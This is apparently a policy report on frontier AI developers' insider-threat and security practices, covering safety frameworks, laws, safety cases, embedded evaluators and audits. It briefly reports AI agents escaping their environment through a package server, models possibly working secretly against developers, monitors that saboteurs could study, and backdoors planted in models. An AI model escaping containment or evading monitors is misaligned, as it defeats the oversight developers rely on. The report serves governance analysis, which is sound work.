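On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, was in place. It was the first model for which the company adopted the standard. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended a footnote in its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic counted as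 sophisticated anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the people best placed to steal or alter the weights.

There was a case for the change, because stopping people who need the weights for their work is very hard, and a company should not promise more protection than it can deliver. However, RAND places disgruntled employees at SL3, alongside criminal gangs, so the amended standard required less than SL3 in this respect. A standard is also a poor test of readiness if the company can relax it the week before it has to meet it.

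Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the new version as a voluntary framework and says the changes draw on more than two years of experience with the old one. The edition in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around Risk Reports and a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and sets rules for external review of the reports. It covers the old safety levels only in an appendix of notes.

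Anthropic sets out its security plans in its roadmap. One goal it announced in February was to keep central records of its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. This would address sabotage as well as theft. But the goal is weaker than a requirement because Anthropic can change the roadmap, though it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to meet it. The public version omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is a reasonable precaution against outsiders, but full-time staff and the board see the whole text, so a malicious full-time employee could read it too.

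Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releases remain. In his view, Anthropic promises to make a good argument, and then "They decide what is a good argument." External review could answer this objection if reviewers are free enough to disagree in public.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the passages METR quotes, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities and during development for models with "Critical" ones. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second policy to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

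That document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts risks into tiers according to what a model can do. Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier. It says it has treated some models as having reached one because it couldn't rule that out. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since better methods may draw out more. Both practices are sensible given the limits of testing. OpenAI's commitment on outside experts is looser, since it says only that it "may" consult them.

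The insider controls in OpenAI's framework are more specific. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and by default restricts what a running model can send out. Access to unreleased weights can require approval from several people. The framework doesn't mention a similar approval for changes to training code or data, although OpenAI lists training data among its critical assets. OpenAI says its list of measures is incomplete, so it may have an unpublished rule of this kind.

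After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring its strictest security for work involving Astra or models built for cyber tasks. It said a significant number of these workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to systems that qualify, and that it would move safety work first.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests and applies some protections before a model reaches these levels. Since April 2026 it has also tracked lower levels in some areas.

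For misuse risks, the new version requires "Security Level 2+". According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, so the label doesn't make clear how much of SL3 Google has adopted. The commentary describes the higher standard as an improvement but the new governance section as thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

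| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Risk Reports, with rules for external review | Tests before release; outside experts optional | Early-warning tests and safety case reviews |
| Layered safeguards | Roadmap goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | Controls on networks, devices and staff, plus safeguards that depend on the model's risk tier | Some protections before a critical level, more at it |
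| Insiders | Sophisticated insiders outside ASL-3 from May 2025; since 2026, a goal of searching development records | Screening, training, monitoring and multi-party approval for weights | Added to SL2 as part of "Security Level 2+" |

All three companies promise more testing than they did two years ago, but each still decides for itself whether the results are good enough. They discuss insiders mostly in connection with the security of model weights. Anthropic has promised reports on sabotage risk for its most capable models, but these cover sabotage by the model, not by an engineer.

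### Safety cases

Google's reviews depend on safety cases, which the nuclear industry also uses. A safety case states a claim, such as that an oil platform's crew can escape a fire, and supports it with evidence. The operator must prove that the plant is safe, rather than relying on an inspector to find problems.

British regulators already used forms of this approach for nuclear sites and chemical works when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and a 1992 law required it.

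The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, and it should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open and others unclassified, and the customer accepted the result. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people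 who operate and maintain the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger.

Leveson's related criticism is that engineers whose company asks them to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could cause harm. Zvi Mowshowitz sees the same problem in AI, writing that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it.

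AI companies first used safety cases mainly for releases. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large internal uses of models that can do advanced AI research. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases even earlier, for training runs.

The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for writing safety cases earlier, since the model that led it was still in research. A safety case for a training run would need evidence that agents can't leave their environment and that someone will stop the run if they do. It should also show that no single employee could alter the training data unnoticed. But the developer would have to write it before knowing what the new model can do. The safest argument would therefore rely on containment that holds even if the model is much more capable than expected,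 with fixed points at which staff pause the run to test it. If the developer instead argued that earlier runs had gone well, it would repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case.

### What the law requires

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and developers that don't sign it have to show compliance in some other way. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

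Under the code, signatories must set risk tiers that they can measure, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, meaning one "that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). Their security goals have to cover insiders, and the code lists background checks for people who could gain access to unreleased weights. If someone steals weights, the company has five days to report it. OpenAI's framework follows the code closely, with almost the same headings for its security measures.

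California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires companies to publish their own rules. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

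California law requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It addresses tampering and insiders more directly than RAND did, at least for the weights. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but tampering with weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a company found a backdoor before it had hurt anyone, this rule wouldn't require the company to tell the state, and other companies might never learn how the saboteur planted it.

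SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. A data engineer who sees a colleague tampering with a file may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new state office will oversee the developers.

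According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed a federal law in June 2026 that would build on three "recent and pending state laws": these two and Illinois's SB 315. A federal law would spare developers from following several sets of state rules. How well it protected against sabotage would depend on whether Congress also copied the gaps in the state laws.

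### What remains voluntary

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could improve oversight, because companies now judge most of their own safeguards. However, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk bad publicity but no penalty under the accord.

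NSPM-11, which Trump issued in June, gives the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff. An ordinary background check doesn't show what intelligence agencies know about an applicant's foreign contacts, so this help could identify risky applicants whom a company would otherwise hire. Because many AI researchers have family abroad, it could also exclude innocent people based on evidence they can't see or challenge.

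The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without federal approval. This is one of the few written rules that treat an unauthorised change to a model as seriously as theft. It would apply if an executive ordered a secret loyalty to be built into a model.

The agencies must follow the memorandum, but AI companies can decline the partnerships. A company that wants help with vetting cannot force the agencies to provide it, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights and the agencies can act only if they have the funding.

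## What reviewers, surveys and employees report is done

Someone independent has to look inside a company to find out whether its staff follow a published policy. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research do this in a pilot review that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each organisation sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents.

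### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

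OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier reviews, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary omits a minor detail or a serious finding. The summary was also out of date when it appeared, because it described the monitoring system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review.

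OpenAI accepted that the weaknesses existed, so the two organisations' motives matter little here. They had reason to be gentle, because they need companies to invite them back, but also reason to find flaws, because doing so shows donors that their work matters. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, partly to evaluate monitoring systems.

It is harder to know how many weaknesses remain. Two reviewers who work separately can estimate this from how much their findings overlap. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's flaws. If she has also found half of all the flaws there are, the total is

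12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unfound. The real number remaining would probably be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Companies could publish such counts without telling an attacker anything useful.

In a similar review earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and also found several new weaknesses. Nobody has published a comparable review of most other developers, so their monitoring could be better or much worse.

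### Evaluators with desks in the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The terms they later agreed to are quite different.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It grants less to newer partners such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

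OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's behavioural tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

| Review | Staff and length | Access | Publication |
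|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary, with redactions the reviewers couldn't independently disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
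| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, tests, safety case documents and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer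 who suspected his manager of tampering with a model could therefore hardly report it to Apollo in confidence. OpenAI answers that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine may read the terms harshly, but Apollo's published terms do let OpenAI select which staff the assessors can interview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The published descriptions also don't mention testing whether an employee could poison training data or switch off a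 monitor.

Money could also affect the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. Another Anthropic evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture and Anthropic both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand evaluation capacity. An evaluator with that much business at stake may find it hard to publish a damaging report.

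Some evidence suggests that a reviewer can criticise a company and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI systems automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

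A review can be unreliable even when the reviewers have good access. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the agents overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour as the company's AI monitors, the review adds less protection than it seems to.

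### How much an audit can assure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The higher the level, the more auditors check for themselves instead of relying on what the company tells them.

| Level | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
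| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the whole company, with less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors could examine a model's internals, its training process, and the company's records of computing use and governance, and could interview staff. They would get more access at higher levels.

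The level of an audit determines who could hide sabotage from it. An AAL-2 audit might help find a backdoor planted by one engineer, because the company wants it found and has no reason to mislead the auditor. A chief executive who ordered a backdoor also influences what the auditor sees, and only AAL-4 is designed to rule out that kind of deception.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than earlier reviews did, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. OpenAI's four assessments examine narrower questions, which is more typical of AAL-1. This comparison is rough and is not Brundage and colleagues' own grading, because they described the levels before any of these agreements existed.

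They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Under this rule, parts of the July review of OpenAI might have been withdrawn before the public read them.

Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the paper's advice. But it also proposes restrictions on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body to audit the auditors.

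### Evaluators as a path for leaks

Companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that on 5 October, weeks after endorsing editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

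The worry is reasonable, because one breach at a group that works with several companies could expose secrets from all of them, just as one fault at Irregular affected four developers. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR (2026) says it lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see, and restricts which programs can run on its computers.

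A few evaluators shouldn't add much to the number of people a company has to trust. RAND suggested a limit of 100 staff who can run code on a model's weights. If a company is already at that limit, adding six evaluators would raise the total by 6%, and the risk of theft would rise by about as much if evaluators are as trustworthy as employees. The risk of sabotage would rise less if the evaluators could read the company's systems but not change them.

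Some of the proposed precautions would weaken the reviews. One is to have employees watch the evaluators at work, but staff may be less willing to admit a mistake if a colleague is listening. Another is to bar anyone embedded at one company from also working at another. This would limit how far a secret could spread, but the few people with the necessary skills could then review fewer companies.

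Deciding what to redact is hardest when information is both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the risk. Details of how a company rewards its model during training might be an example. Anthropic's arrangement with METR deals with this fairly well, because METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

### What employees say

Employees see things that reviewers don't, including what happens when no review is under way. But those who speak publicly have often left on bad terms, and anonymous accounts are hard to verify.

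In November 2026, Reuters published an account of security at OpenAI, which NDTV carried, based mainly on five unnamed people familiar with the company. They said some staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

Their main complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in one shared repository. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged spies, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

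Being able to read code doesn't let someone change it, so the complaint bears more directly on theft than on sabotage. But a saboteur who can read a monitoring system's code can learn what it misses.

Three of the five also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including test environments. Staff often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes weren't always checked for security problems. This account fits the Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped through the package server. OpenAI says it now reviews the security of its tools regularly.

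Some outside evidence supports the complaints about access. Hacktron AI, a security company, says that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach some internal systems, including the shared repository. Hacktron benefits from publicising such a break-in, but OpenAI thanked the researchers for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

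OpenAI may not be unusual. Another security company, Cathedral Systems, said in October that it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records.

Few of the critics have given their names. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a dispute with the company, but the terms OpenAI published about six weeks later are consistent with his account.

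There are signs that OpenAI is taking security more seriously. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that in August an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If the account is accurate, a move that large suggests that management thought the earlier arrangements were inadequate.

A court may eventually test some of these claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's claims, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal records that no outside reviewer has seen.

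### Surveys and scorecards

Researchers outside the companies have less evidence. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, said in September 2026 that companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards, and that published tests may not represent how staff use the models. He called this a possible factor in recent incidents but didn't point to a specific case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The companies' reports confirm that they switched safeguards off for some tests, but don't show how often they do so in other work.

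Surveys of experts mostly show what people think companies *should* do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent a list of 50 possible safety practices to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that companies building advanced AI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. The list also included a two-person rule for critical decisions, such as changes to training data. The survey records how much experts agreed before most companies had published safety policies, but their agreement doesn't mean that companies will fund these practices.

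The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, tries to grade what companies do. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says they used public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

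Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (민, 2026). No company got an A in any category.

This method may reward disclosure more than safe practice. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with an F, did not answer the questionnaire. They may have poor safeguards that they don't want to report, or they may have lost marks only for not answering. Outsiders can't tell which from the grades, and would learn more from an inspection of just one of the three than from another questionnaire. Mistral also objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach of publishing models for anyone to download and modify.

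Companies that do answer surveys can get credit for safeguards that work badly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside organisations, including Pattern Labs (later renamed Irregular), had tested its o3 model before release. The answer was relevant to whether OpenAI used outside testers, but no questionnaire of this kind would have revealed that a contractor's test environment had an open internet connection.

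The institute has its own agenda. Its president, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, and low grades help his case. But some of its findings are easy to check. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped the conditions under which they had said they would halt development, and anyone can compare the old and new policies. Outsiders can check much less about controls against insiders. None of the six categories is devoted to them, and a company that published the details needed for a grade would also show a potential saboteur which controls to avoid.
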